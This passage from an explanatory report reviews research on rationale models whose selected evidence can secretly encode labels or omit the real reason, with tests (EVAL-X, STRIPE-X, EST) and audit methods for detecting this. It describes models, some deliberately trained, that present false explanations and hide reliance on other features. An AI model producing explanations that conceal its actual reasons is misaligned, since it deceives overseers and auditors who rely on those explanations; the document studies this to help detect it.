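The jointly trained models left out the extra feature most of the time, with one exception. Lemma 2 predicts that an ideal jointly trained model would never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the remaining selections to imperfect training and, for L2X, to a limit that left room for the extra feature.

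The omission did not make the models less accurate. On the first dataset, INVASE predicted 71.3 per cent of labels correctly and REAL-X 70.1 per cent. The evaluator scored 66.8 per cent on INVASE's selections and 68.6 per cent on REAL-X's. The choice of features seems to have given the INVASE predictor a few extra points of accuracy, far fewer than the choice of pixel gave L2X. However, REAL-X selected more irrelevant features on this dataset, 10.7 per cent of its selections compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE.

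This is good evidence that joint training omits control-flow features, since the researchers wrote the rule that produced the labels. It is weaker evidence about text, where few labels follow a decision tree whose branches use separate sets of features.

### Rationales that change with a synonym

Zheng and colleagues swapped words without changing a sentence's meaning to test whether the rationale would stay the same. The rationale changed in about 34 per cent of cases for the model with continuous weights and 23 per cent for the model trained by sampling.

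To make the swaps, they had the language model BERT propose 30 words for a gap in the sentence, and accepted a word only if a synonym dictionary also listed it. Five graduate students then checked 100 of the swaps. They judged that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the original rationale was still adequate in all 91. Some swaps damaged the grammar, such as by replacing "has" with "have", so odd English may have caused a few of the observed changes.

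The two models differ more than the headline figures suggest. In the sampling model, 78 per cent of the changes in selection were at the swapped word itself, compared with 30 per cent in the model with continuous weights. Given these shares and the number of words that changed in each sentence, 100 swaps would alter the selection of about five other words in the first model and about 30 in the second. In the second model, any weight above zero counted as a selection, so a tiny change in weight could add a word to the rationale or remove one.

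Some of these changes leak information, according to the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues prove. If swapping a word changes the selection even though that word is outside the rationale both before and after the swap, the selection reveals something about a word the user doesn't see. This information may be trivial, such as whether the review said "story" or "narrative", so feature leakage of this kind does not by itself amount to label encoding.

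The study counted only swaps that left the label unchanged, so in every change it recorded, two different masks led to the same label. A selector that used several masks to encode each label would produce this pattern, but so would one that used no code and chose between two equally good words. The second explanation fits somewhat better because adjectives and adverbs, which contain most of the sentiment, were relatively stable. Instability is therefore evidence that the selector is opaque, but not that it hides its reasons.

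The matching study, in which graduate students got 45 of 80 pairs right, supports the same limited conclusion. With so few answers, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 67 per cent, so they may have understood nothing about the selector or enough to be right two times out of three.

Both models were also weak, choosing the correct label out of five only 43 and 47 per cent of the time. A more accurate selector might be more stable, although the more accurate of these two was less stable. Zheng and colleagues tested only one trained model of each type.

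### Sensible and senseless rationales from the same data

Azzolin and colleagues trained several graph networks with their usual loss functions, without trying to make the explanations misleading. They converted sentences from film reviews and pictures of digits into graphs whose nodes were words or patches of the picture. The rejection rates in the table come from their test, EST, which deletes unselected parts of the graph and rejects an explanation if the whole model's label ever changes.

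| Data | Design | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | What the model tended to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Film reviews | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Film reviews | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The entire sentence |

SMGNN labelled most digits correctly while selecting background. Azzolin and colleagues measured how well each model's scores ranked the digit's patches above the rest, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GSAT scored 82.5 and SMGNN scored 43.2, slightly below chance. SMGNN's score varied a good deal between training runs, so some runs probably selected more of the digit than others.

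On film reviews, SMGNN selected the emotional words that a reader would expect, so no design is safe or unsafe on all data. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's selections are safe, since SMGNN and DIR were almost equally accurate on the reviews, but DIR often selected commas and full stops. The models also didn't need a code to perform well, since GSAT selected the digits themselves and was more accurate than SMGNN.

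The zero in the last row is misleading. GSAT kept the entire sentence, so the test had nothing to delete and no explanation could fail it.

Ten combinations of design and dataset performed well enough to analyse. In seven of them, the test rejected about half or more of the explanations. For molecules, for example, GSAT and SMGNN tended to select single atoms only weakly related to the label, whereas a chemist would look for groups of atoms.

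Azzolin and colleagues adjusted the settings to make the explanations short, so their figure of seven out of ten doesn't estimate how often models in use hide their reasons. They cut the share of the graph that DIR selects from 60 to 10 per cent for the film reviews, and from 50 to 1 per cent for the artificial graphs of red and blue nodes. Accuracy fell by only about two points each time. They also added a comma and a full stop to every film-review graph as separate nodes, which a model could easily use as a code. The results are evidence that ordinary loss functions can, but don't always, lead to codes when the rationale has to be very short.

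### Checking a claim without reading it

The most direct evidence on text comes from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025). The model receives a claim, such as that the film composer Harris Jayaraj is Indian, and a passage from Wikipedia. It has to decide whether the passage supports or refutes the claim, which is impossible to judge without knowing the claim. On the test data, a network trained on the passages alone was right only 56 per cent of the time, while one that also read the claims was right 92 per cent.

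Holvoet measures unfaithfulness as a difference in accuracy:

u = accuracy of m_p(r) − accuracy of m*(r)

Here r is the rationale, m_p is the model's own predictor, and m* is an outside classifier that was trained on full texts and never learned how the selector chooses rationales. If both are right 85 per cent of the time, u is 0. If the model's own predictor is right 85 per cent of the time and the outside classifier only 50 per cent, u is 0.35, and the predictor has probably learned something about the selection that the outside classifier can't use.

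The thesis reports 14 ordinary training runs with one jointly trained design, in which both parts were BERT networks. Half the runs kept 10 per cent of the text and half kept 20 per cent. The runs otherwise differed only in the random numbers they started from. Four runs show the range, with accuracy measured on validation data.

| Text kept | Share of the claim selected | Own predictor | Outside classifier | u |
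|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 87% | 84% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 2% | 85% | 49% | 0.36 |
| 20% | 70% | 87% | 87% | 0.00 |
| 20% | 4% | 86% | 49% | 0.37 |

In the second and fourth runs, the predictor checked claims it had hardly seen. In five of the 14 runs, the outside classifier scored between 49 and 55 per cent, about chance, although the models' own predictors scored between 78 and 86. In eight others, u was between 0 and 0.11. The remaining run fell between these two groups, with a u of 0.21. Four of the five worst runs kept only 10 per cent of the text, so shorter rationales may again make codes more likely, but 14 runs are too few to be sure.

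The outside classifier had trained on full texts, so fragments are out-of-distribution inputs, and the blanks alone could cause a low score. The missing claim makes this explanation much less convincing. A passage alone hardly predicts the label, so if the predictor receives only words from the passage, nearly all of its information about the label has to come from which words the selector chose.

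Holvoet then added a penalty for selecting any word of the claim, to test how well a model could do without the claim. Nine of the ten runs with this penalty selected at most 2 per cent of the claim, and their predictors were still right 70 to 82 per cent of the time. For one claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, the rationale was almost entirely the words "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia", several of them repeated, and the model answered correctly that the passage supported the claim. Because of the penalty, these runs show only what a selector can do, and the evidence that it also happens without the penalty comes from the five ordinary runs.

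Nobody knows what code these models used. Holvoet looked for a pattern in the rationales and found none. A standard method for estimating how much each word contributed to the prediction was too slow on such long texts to give reliable results.

As a remedy, the thesis proposes adding a term to the loss that grows with the squared difference between the outputs of the model's own predictor and the outside classifier on the same rationale. This penalises a private code, because only the model's own predictor can use it. Average unfaithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.08 when rationales contained 10 per cent of the text, and from 0.11 to 0.03 when they contained 20 per cent. Accuracy fell by about two points at the shorter length and hardly changed at the longer one.

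The new loss rewards almost the same thing that u measures, so a lower u was expected. The share of the claim selected is a more independent check. It ranged from 59 to 99 per cent across the ten runs with the new loss, compared with 2 to 94 per cent without it. One of the ten runs with the new loss still had a u of 0.20, so the new loss reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

The evidence was weaker on a second task, judging answers to reading questions. The five ordinary models were right only 59 to 65 per cent of the time, which left little accuracy for a code to explain. In the run with the largest gap, the predictor scored 61 per cent and the outside classifier scored 50.

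### Joint and separate training

Nearly all of these results come from models whose selector and predictor are trained together, so the two can develop a code gradually. This is true of L2X, INVASE, BASE-X, the graph networks, both models in the word-swap study and the models in the thesis.

The evidence on separate training comes mainly from the mask and punctuation tests, in which FRESH usually revealed less than the jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues. On the medical trials, though, FRESH's masks predicted 38.9 per cent of its decisions, against 33.5 per cent for the joint model. The joint model performed poorly on that task, so it may have had little to encode. FRESH also scored 11.1 per cent when one of 20 discussion topics was predicted from the mask, where chance is 5 per cent. Its first classifier may have chosen different positions for different topics, or the important words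 may appear in different places depending on the topic.

The missing-claim test would suit FRESH well. If FRESH's extractor often left out the claim and its final classifier still judged claims accurately, separate training would not have prevented a code. Holvoet expects independent training to keep the selector to its proper task, but did not test this. That expectation is reasonable for a selector that learns only from human markings, but less certain for FRESH, whose scores come from a network that has already learned to classify the text.

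REAL-X offers some reassurance about a different arrangement, in which the predictor never learns from the selector's choices. This prevented large gaps on digits and restored the control-flow feature, but neither result concerns text.

### Codes and dominant selectors

The evidence is much stronger for label encoding than for dominant selectors. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the dominant selector only with fictional models, and most of the measurements would not detect one. For example, if a selector chooses the label for hidden reasons and passes along the word "terrible", an outside classifier will also output "negative", and u will be zero.

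The difference in accuracy would be zero even in the "Iran" example, where the rationale omitted the main reason. The predictor there learned to treat "disappointed" as 90 per cent reliable. An outside classifier would treat it as 62 per cent reliable, but both would still output "negative". A measure that compared the two probabilities would reveal the gap. The eight runs in the thesis with a low u may therefore be free of codes, but they could still contain selectors that omit the main reason.

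Deleting unselected text and letting the selector choose again is a more direct test, because removing "Iran" would change the label. Azzolin and colleagues rejected only 4.3 per cent of SMGNN's explanations of film reviews this way, which is the best evidence that a trained model can show the reasons for its labels. They tried a limited number of deletions per sentence and no substitutions, so the true figure may be higher.

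In the thesis's five bad runs, the predictors could not have compared the claim with the passage, so the selector must have done so. The selector made most of the decision in those runs, as the critics suspect, and conveyed the result through its choice of words. The evidence still lacks a measured case in which a selector based its decision on one piece of evidence and passed on another that was convincing in itself.

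### Language models that quote their evidence

Large language models can also select evidence by quoting the part of a document that supports their answer. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compares quoting before answering with answering before quoting in GPT-4 and Gemini, and examines whether mistakes in the quotations go together with mistakes in the answers. Neither order makes the model a select-then-predict model, because it still has the entire document available when it writes the answer. To guarantee that the excluded text did not affect the answer, a developer would have to send the quotation alone to a second model. If neither model had trained on the other's output, they would have had little opportunity to develop a private code, but the first could still choose its quotation to suit an answer it had already reached.

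Other recent tests examine explanations that language models write in their own words. *RFEval* (2026) altered the reasoning of twelve open-source models on 7,186 problems and checked whether the reasoning stayed consistent with the answer and influenced it. By these criteria, 49.7 per cent of the outputs were unfaithful. This rate can't be applied to select-then-predict models, because their predictors see only the selected text.

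*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) offers a closer parallel to the mask test. It trained language models so that another network could decode the result of an automatic check from the internal representation of a written rationale. On a programming task, the result was decodable in 98.6 per cent of cases, but the rationales described unrelated algorithms.

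## Whether tests can tell an explanation from a code

Some trained models pass on real evidence and others pass on a code, so people who rely on rationales need a test that tells the two apart. A sufficiency test gives the rationale to a judge, usually another classifier, and measures how often the judge gets the label right. But if the judge is trained on the selector's own choices, it will learn the selector's code too.

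### A judge that learns the code

Researchers sometimes use FRESH, the method that trains its parts separately, to score ways of choosing words. They train a new classifier on the selected text and take high accuracy as a sign of a good selection. Suppose a selector passes on only a full stop from every positive review and only a comma from every negative one. The new classifier would soon learn to label full stops positive and commas negative, and the selector would get an almost perfect score.

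ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) tests an explanation by blanking out whatever it marks as important, training a new classifier on the rest, and measuring how far accuracy falls. A large fall counts in the explanation's favour. However, the positions of the blanks can also give the new classifier information, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) show how this distorts the score in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a model classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so the tester blanks it out. The new classifier then learns that blanks on the left mean "left", and its accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the correct explanation the worst possible score.

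Rong and colleagues express the problem as an identity. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the picture after blanking, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The tester wants only the first term on the right, which is the information from the remaining pixels. The second term is the information from the mask, and the third can cancel it. If the blanks show exactly which pixels are missing, the third term is zero and the mask's contribution remains in full. In the left-or-right example, with both sides equally common, the remaining pixels add 0 bits and the mask adds 1 bit, which is enough to determine the answer.

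This leak makes explanations look worse when the tester removes the marked pixels and better when the tester keeps them. Rong and colleagues propose filling the gaps so that a classifier cannot easily detect them. That would stop a code based on positions in a picture, but not one based on commas and full stops.

An explanation's ROAR score can also improve when the explanation gains no information about how the model works. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered explanations of images using rules that drew on neither the model nor the data. These changes often improved the ROAR score, mainly because the test gives better scores to blurry masks. The score based on FRESH was expected to agree with the usual sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, but *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) found a statistically significant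 correlation in only four cases. A good result on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the others.

### Three coins and two tests

An evaluation can favor an encoding explanation even if it ignores the mask. An encoding explanation is one whose choice of content reveals something about the label that the content itself does not. Puli and colleagues prove this for ROAR and FRESH using an example with three coins, where coin c determines which of coins a and b the label matches 90 per cent of the time. The encoding selector shows the coin that c picks out and never shows c.

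Their proof treats FRESH as a test on the text left over after removing the rationale, but Jain and colleagues, who designed FRESH, train the final classifier on the rationale itself. The table gives the accuracy of the best possible judge and shows that the conclusion is the same either way.

| Coins shown | Encoding? | Judge sees the shown coins (high is good) | Judge sees the rest (low is good) |
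|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | Yes | 90% | 50% |
| c, and also a or b | No | 90% | 50% |
| Always a | No | 70% | 70% |
| Always c | No | 50% | 70% |

The encoding selector ties for first place on both tests. A judge that sees the shown coin can be right 90 per cent of the time by repeating its value. A judge that sees the rest gets c and the coin that doesn't matter, so it can only guess. The honest explanation in the second row does no better and needs two coins, so anyone who also prefers short explanations would choose the encoding one.

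### Why EVAL-X is not enough

EVAL-X was meant to solve the first problem. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it as a variation of ROAR whose judge trains on random masks. The judge therefore can't learn the selector's code, and the full stops and commas would score poorly.

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for such a test. A weak detector gives its highest score only to non-encoding explanations. A strong detector scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one, provided it measures the average log-probability that the judge gives to the correct label.

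The proof that it is a weak detector is easy to follow in outline. An explanation gets the highest score only if its content predicts the label as well as the whole input does. The selector's choice then has nothing left to add, so it can't encode anything. But an explanation is supposed to be short, and a short one often cannot reach the highest score. Among explanations that fall short, EVAL-X may prefer a code. With one coin allowed, the encoding selector scores

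0.9 log 0.7 + 0.1 log 0.3 ≈ −0.44

because the judge, seeing only a, gives the matching label a probability of 0.7, and that label is correct 90 per cent of the time. Always showing c scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and always showing a scores −0.61. The encoding selector is the best one-coin explanation by this measure.

This also affects REAL-X, the repair that trains its predictor the same way as the EVAL-X judge. In the earlier tests, REAL-X always selected the feature that determined which others mattered. But when Puli and colleagues allowed it only one feature, it behaved like the encoding selector on at least 80 per cent of their simulated inputs and on every picture in a set they tested.

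Many comparisons, including the digit and X-ray results in the previous section, use the judge's accuracy instead of its log-probability. Accuracy is worse at detecting encoding. In the coin example, the judge would be right 90 per cent of the time with either the encoding explanation or the honest one. Puli and colleagues found such ties in their simulations, so EVAL-X accuracy can fail to be even a weak detector.

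*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how easily a code can pass the test on film reviews. One of its handmade codes picks words by how strongly they are associated with the label a model has already given. With ten words per review, the judge's accuracy was 83.7 per cent, above the cutoff below which a code is suspected. The judge's inference was reasonable, since words associated with positive reviews are evidence of a positive review. But the rule that picked the words used no information about the model except its label.

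### Charging for what the choice reveals

Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ

φ = E[I(E_v; y | x_v = a)]

Here φ measures encoding, as defined earlier. It is the average amount that the selector's choice, E_v, reveals about the label y to someone who already knows the selected content, x_v. It is zero if and only if the explanation is non-encoding. The constant α, which Puli and colleagues set to 20, scales the penalty. The table applies this to the coins.

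| Coins shown | EVAL-X | φ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| c, and also a or b | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The encoding selector drops to last place. A non-encoding explanation can never score worse than having no information, which scores −0.69 when there are two equally common labels. A score clearly below that is therefore a sign of encoding, even if the tester has no other explanation to compare it with.

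To estimate φ, the tester trains a second network to predict whether the selector chose certain positions, given the content at those positions and sometimes also the label. If the label improves the predictions, the choice and the label are connected. In the earlier example, the selector showed height as a sign of pneumonia. Given only that a patient was 170 cm tall, the network would estimate a 50 per cent chance that the selector had shown the height, rising to 90 per cent if it was also given that the patient had pneumonia.

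Puli and colleagues tried the test on pictures made of four patches, with two colour patches on the left and two photographs of a cat or dog on the right. The upper animal determined the label if the colour was blue, and the lower one did if it was red. High scores are good in every column.

| What the selector shows | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that matters | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
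| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One of two colour patches, as a signal for the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that matters | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding selectors below both honest ones. The fourth row shows a dominant selector, which most tests miss. STRIPE-X can detect it because whether the selector shows that patch when it is present depends on the label.

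The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector shows that for any pair of explanations, one encoding and one not, some α is large enough to rank them correctly, but how large depends on the pair. The coin example needs an α of about 2.5, and codes with a smaller φ need a larger α. With two labels and α = 20, the proof covers codes whose φ is above about 0.035, a third of the coin example's. Raising α further would catch codes with a smaller φ but would also magnify errors in estimating φ. At α = 20, an error of 0.05 would already lower the score of a non-encoding explanation by a full point.

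The judge can also be wrong. Puli and colleagues describe a judge that has mistakenly learned to output "1" when given one irrelevant input and "0" when given another. A selector that used these two inputs as a code would get a perfect EVAL-X score.

A bigger obstacle for free text is probably that STRIPE-X has to estimate how often the selector picks a particular set of positions, so the same sets must recur. They recur with four patches, but a selector that picks any 14 words from a 145-word review has so many possible sets that it may never pick the same one twice.

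### A language model's choice of words

Puli and colleagues avoided this problem by using very uniform reviews. The first sentence of each of the 10,000 texts described the writer's day with one adjective and the movie with another, and only the adjectives varied. The second sentence either confirmed this description or was an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3, a language model, for the sentiment about the movie and the words that explained it, then tested the five most common selections of words, which covered 8,136 reviews.

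The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. In a review where the day was "resplendent" and the movie "hollow", the model selected only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". It left out the second sentence in more than 70 per cent of cases, although that sentence determined which adjective counted.

Puli and colleagues stress that the model did this even though the prompt requested non-encoding explanations. But the prompt called for all the words the model had looked at and also for as few words as possible, and these instructions conflict. The result is still good evidence that the words a language model selects can omit something essential, and that STRIPE-X can find the omission without anyone knowing what to look for. It isn't evidence of an arbitrary code, because "hollow" was a real reason for the negative label,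 and someone with the whole review could easily have found the missing sentence.

### Explanations known to be false

Another way to evaluate a test is to give it explanations known to be false and count how many it rejects. Azzolin and colleagues did this by training graph classifiers to give the right label while presenting a prearranged, irrelevant part of the graph as the explanation for each class: a green or violet node, background patches in pictures of digits, common atoms in molecules, or a comma or full stop in film reviews.

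The experiments covered three designs on each of four datasets. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose in three of the twelve combinations and never fell by more than two percentage points. The largest rise, from 42 to 95 per cent, was for a design that normally does badly on digits, so the code seems to have helped it learn. The explanations closely matched the prearranged ones in all but one combination, where the test reviews differed from those used in training.

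Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Azzolin and colleagues then applied several standard faithfulness scores, allowing each up to 50 altered versions of every graph. A sufficiency score rejects an explanation if any alteration outside it changes the model's label or makes its prediction very uncertain. A necessity score rejects an explanation if altering it leaves the label unchanged. The table shows the percentage of false explanations rejected, with the range across the three designs.

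| What the test does | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes everything outside the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Deletes random links outside it | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Replaces the outside with part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Deletes the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

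A perfect test would score 100 per cent throughout. The third row varies the most, from 99 per cent on digits and molecules to almost zero on coloured nodes. The 99 per cent on digits is less impressive than it looks, because the replacement test rejects many explanations there whether or not they are false. Azzolin and colleagues also trained models to show everything relevant to the label. A good test should reject almost none of these models' explanations, but the replacement test rejected 35 to 86 per cent of them on digits.

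Deleting the explanation is a poor test because anything that carries a code will look necessary. The predictor needs the violet node to output "positive", so removing the node disrupts the prediction even though the node has nothing to do with the true reason.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found similar trouble with explanations of a different kind, curves that show how a model's output changes with one input. It tested five established measures on pairs of explanations whose correct order was known in advance. Two measures ordered them reliably. Two systematically scored the damaged explanation above the faithful one, and the fifth scored a scrambled curve above the intact one.

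### Looking for a change outside the rationale

The last row of the table is Azzolin and colleagues' own test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation in place and looks for any larger part of the input that contains it and gets a different label. In symbols, for a graph G with explanation R,

EST(R, G) = max d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′))), taken over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

The selector e and predictor g both run again on the reduced graph G′, and d measures how much the output changes. This check is needed to address the critics' argument because it lets the selector choose again. Camburu's proposal, which feeds only the selected words back into the whole model, is the special case where G′ = R.

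The coloured-node example shows why the larger search helps. In the earlier graph with four blue nodes and five red ones, the model shows the green node and answers "negative". If the tester deletes everything except the green node, there is still no blue majority, so the label stays negative and the explanation passes. It also passes a necessity test, because the predictor can't classify the graph without the green node. EST can instead delete two red nodes, leaving four blue and three red. The model then answers "positive" although the green node is still there, so the green node was not a sufficient reason for "negative".

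Nobody can try every possible G′, so EST keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half and repeats this 50 times. For the graph with nine coloured nodes, about one attempt in four leaves a blue majority, so 50 attempts will almost certainly produce one. For a graph with 20 blue nodes and 60 red, fewer than one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. This is probably why EST rejected only about half of the false explanations on this dataset. With up to 1,000 attempts per graph, its rejection rate for one design rose to about 65 per cent, while the other scores levelled off at about 17 per cent or did not improve.

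EST's main strength is combining these rates with few false alarms. It rejected about 1 per cent of the explanations that showed everything relevant on coloured nodes and 1 to 7 per cent on digits, but those explanations came from models trained to show everything. A reduced input is often out of distribution, and a model may change its label for that reason alone. EST cannot distinguish this from a real dependence on the missing words. Azzolin and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because they consider it worse to trust a false explanation. That is reasonable for an audit, but it would make EST a harsh way to rank models whose explanations are faithful.

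EST also can't detect padding. An explanation that contains the real reason and a lot of irrelevant text will pass, as GSAT's whole-sentence explanations did. A developer could therefore improve a model's EST result just by making its rationales longer, so the rejection rate means little without the average rationale length.

Another experiment resembles the dominant selector more closely than anything in the previous section. Azzolin and colleagues added coloured patches to pictures of digits, with a different colour for each digit, and trained two models to show only the digit as their explanation. The explanations looked excellent, but when the researchers swapped the colours for those of other digits, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent for one model and 3.4 per cent for the other. EST rejected 51 and 54 per cent of these explanations, and the test that deletes random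 links rejected none and 16 per cent. Someone who suspected the colours and changed them would have learned much more than from any of the general tests.

### What an auditor can establish

How much an outside auditor can find out depends on what the developer lets them use. With only a record of texts, rationales and labels, they can train a network to predict the label from the masks and estimate EVAL-X. They can also estimate STRIPE-X if the same selections recur often enough. To study the model rather than the data, they would use the model's labels instead of the true ones. A very low STRIPE-X score would be good evidence of encoding. But the record can't confirm that the model computed the label from the rationale alone, because it would look the same if a company ran an ordinary classifier on the full text and printed a few plausible words beside the label.

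An auditor who can also submit new texts can run EST and change suspicious words directly. If a single edit outside the rationale changes the label, that proves the rationale did not determine the label by itself, although the auditor may still have to ask whether the edited text was too strange to count. Finding no such edit proves much less. If 50 random edits to a text leave its label unchanged, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 6 per cent of edits of that kind would change it. An edit that random deletion rarely produces, such as changing "Iran" to "Hawaii", could still change the label.

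An audit is much stronger when the auditor has access to the selector and predictor as separate programs. The auditor can then verify that the predictor receives only the rationale. They can also watch the selector's probabilities, which may shift after an edit even if the label stays the same. And they can choose the predictor's input. If giving it a comma instead of a full stop changes its output from "positive" to "negative", the punctuation is working as a code. To test for the subtler problem with "disappointed", they could take the word from reviews that don't mention Iran and see whether the predictor still treats it as near-certain evidence of a negative review.

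STRIPE-X is harder to use on some kinds of data. Azzolin and colleagues point out that its judge has to be trained on inputs with parts removed at random, and removing nodes from a graph can change its correct label. For example, if a graph is positive when it has more blue nodes than red, removing two blue nodes from a graph with five blue and four red makes it negative, but the judge would still be trained to label it positive.

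An auditor with access to the training process can check whether the predictor ever learned from the selector's choices and whether anyone rewarded a prearranged explanation. The false explanations in the benchmark required control over training, which a company selling access to its own model would have. The auditor can also retrain the model from different random starting points, which matters because Holvoet's 14 runs of a single design gave very different results. A clean training process rules out deliberate deception, but ordinary training can also produce a code, so the auditor would still have to test the finished model.

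## What the critique means for safety proposals based on interpretable design

Select-then-predict models belong to a larger family of AI systems in which an opaque part produces human-readable output and a second part acts on it. These designs appeal to people concerned with safety because someone can inspect that output before the system acts. Rudin's argument for interpretable models supports these designs only to the extent that the readable output accounts for the decision.

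| Design | What people can read | What the second part receives |
|---|---|---|
| Select-then-predict model | Selected words | Only those words |
| Concept bottleneck model | Scores for named concepts | Only those scores |
| Executed reasoning | A program | Only the program |
| Rationale added to a question | A short argument for each answer | The arguments and the question |
| Reasoning language model | The model's written working | The working and the whole task |

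In the first three designs, the second part can only have used what is in the readable step. In the last two, it may have used other information, or even ignored the readable step. None of the five designs explains why the first part wrote what it did.

### Named concepts in place of selected words

A concept bottleneck model uses one network to score a list of concepts that people have named, and a second to predict the label from those scores alone. For a chest X-ray, the first network might give "enlarged heart", "fluid in the lungs" and "broken rib" each a score between 0 and 1. The second network, which can be as simple as a weighted sum, uses these three scores to predict whether the patient needs a hospital bed. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

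If the last step is a weighted sum, people can check it by hand, which they can't do with the predictor in most select-then-predict models. But the concept scores in that sum may be wrong. A score of 0.95 for "enlarged heart" is only the first network's estimate, and the heart may be normal, whereas a selected word such as "disappointed" did occur in the review.

The scores can also contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem known as concept leakage. In an invented example, 100 patients all have enlarged hearts, and 54 of them need a bed.

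| Score for "enlarged heart" | Patients | Need a bed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 0.91 | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Either | 100 | 54 | 54% |

A doctor would read scores of 0.97 and 0.91 as "yes", but the second network can learn that 0.97 means "bed" and 0.91 means "no bed", which is right for 82 of the 100 patients. If a tester rounds both scores to 1, the network can be right for only 54. The first network could base the difference between the scores on anything in the picture, such as signs that a technician used a portable machine because the patient was too ill to move.

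Joint training encourages this leak. Scoring 40 patients at 0.91 instead of 0.97 raises the average concept error (cross-entropy) by about 0.03, but the extra information lowers the average label error by about 0.22. Unless the developer gives the concept error far more weight than the label error, the leak lowers the total error.

Rounding the scores prevents this leak, but ten yes-or-no concepts still have 1,024 possible patterns, and the first network could encode a label by scoring a concept incorrectly. Developers can check for this by comparing the scores with doctors' judgements. They can also train the first network on the concepts alone and then freeze it, so that training never rewards it for conveying the label. Neither measure ensures that the network recognises an enlarged heart by its size. If most patients with enlarged hearts had their X-rays taken on a portable machine, the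 network could predict the concept accurately by recognising the machine.

The graph networks that Azzolin and colleagues studied have a similar channel, because they give every node a relevance score between 0 and 1. When the researchers deliberately trained one of these networks, GSAT, to show only a comma or a full stop as its explanation for each film review, it still labelled 82.6 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 84.0 per cent after normal training. They conclude that the network encoded its label in the explanation, including in the relevance scores. Developers recommend these networks for health forecasts and power-grid analysis, and Azzolin and colleagues warn that someone could use such a model to hide its reliance on a protected attribute.

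### Reasoning that a program executes

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought, but the answer may not follow from the reasoning. DebugML, a website where the inventors of one remedy explain their work, warns that convincing reasoning might lead lawyers to trust a program that predicts reoffending, even if the program is biased against racial minorities.

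Their remedy is to make the reasoning executable. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the task into two stages. A language model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and a deterministic solver, such as the interpreter of a programming language, runs the steps to get the answer. For example, suppose someone asks how many tablets a patient needs who takes two tablets three times a day for five days. The model might write a program that multiplies 2, 3 and 5, and the solver would return 30. In symbols,

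answer = E(T(x))

where x is the question, T is the translation by the language model and E is the execution by the solver. Two questions with the same translation always get the same answer, just as two texts with the same rationale get the same label.

Lyu and colleagues originally called this framework "faithful-by-construction". They dropped the phrase from the later abstract of *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), but still said that the design guarantees a faithful explanation of the answer. They also reported that the method beat ordinary chain-of-thought on nine of ten benchmarks. The constraint therefore seems to have helped accuracy on these tasks, whereas select-then-predict models usually lose some accuracy.

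Executed reasoning has an advantage over rationales because the solver doesn't learn, whereas a predictor can learn a private code from the selector's choices. The solver multiplies when the program has a multiplication sign, regardless of what the sign was intended to represent. This rules out the kind of label encoding that joint training produces. Readers have to check the symbolic steps, because the solver doesn't execute the English mixed in with them. Variable names don't affect execution either, so the program would still run if a variable called "income" contained the applicant's age.

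The dominant selector is harder to remove. The language model could work out the answer itself and write a program that only prints 30. That program would obviously not explain the answer, but the same thing can happen less visibly when a task calls for judgement, such as when a bank's model writes a short program for each loan application.

| Applicant | Years at address | Missed payments | Program | Result |
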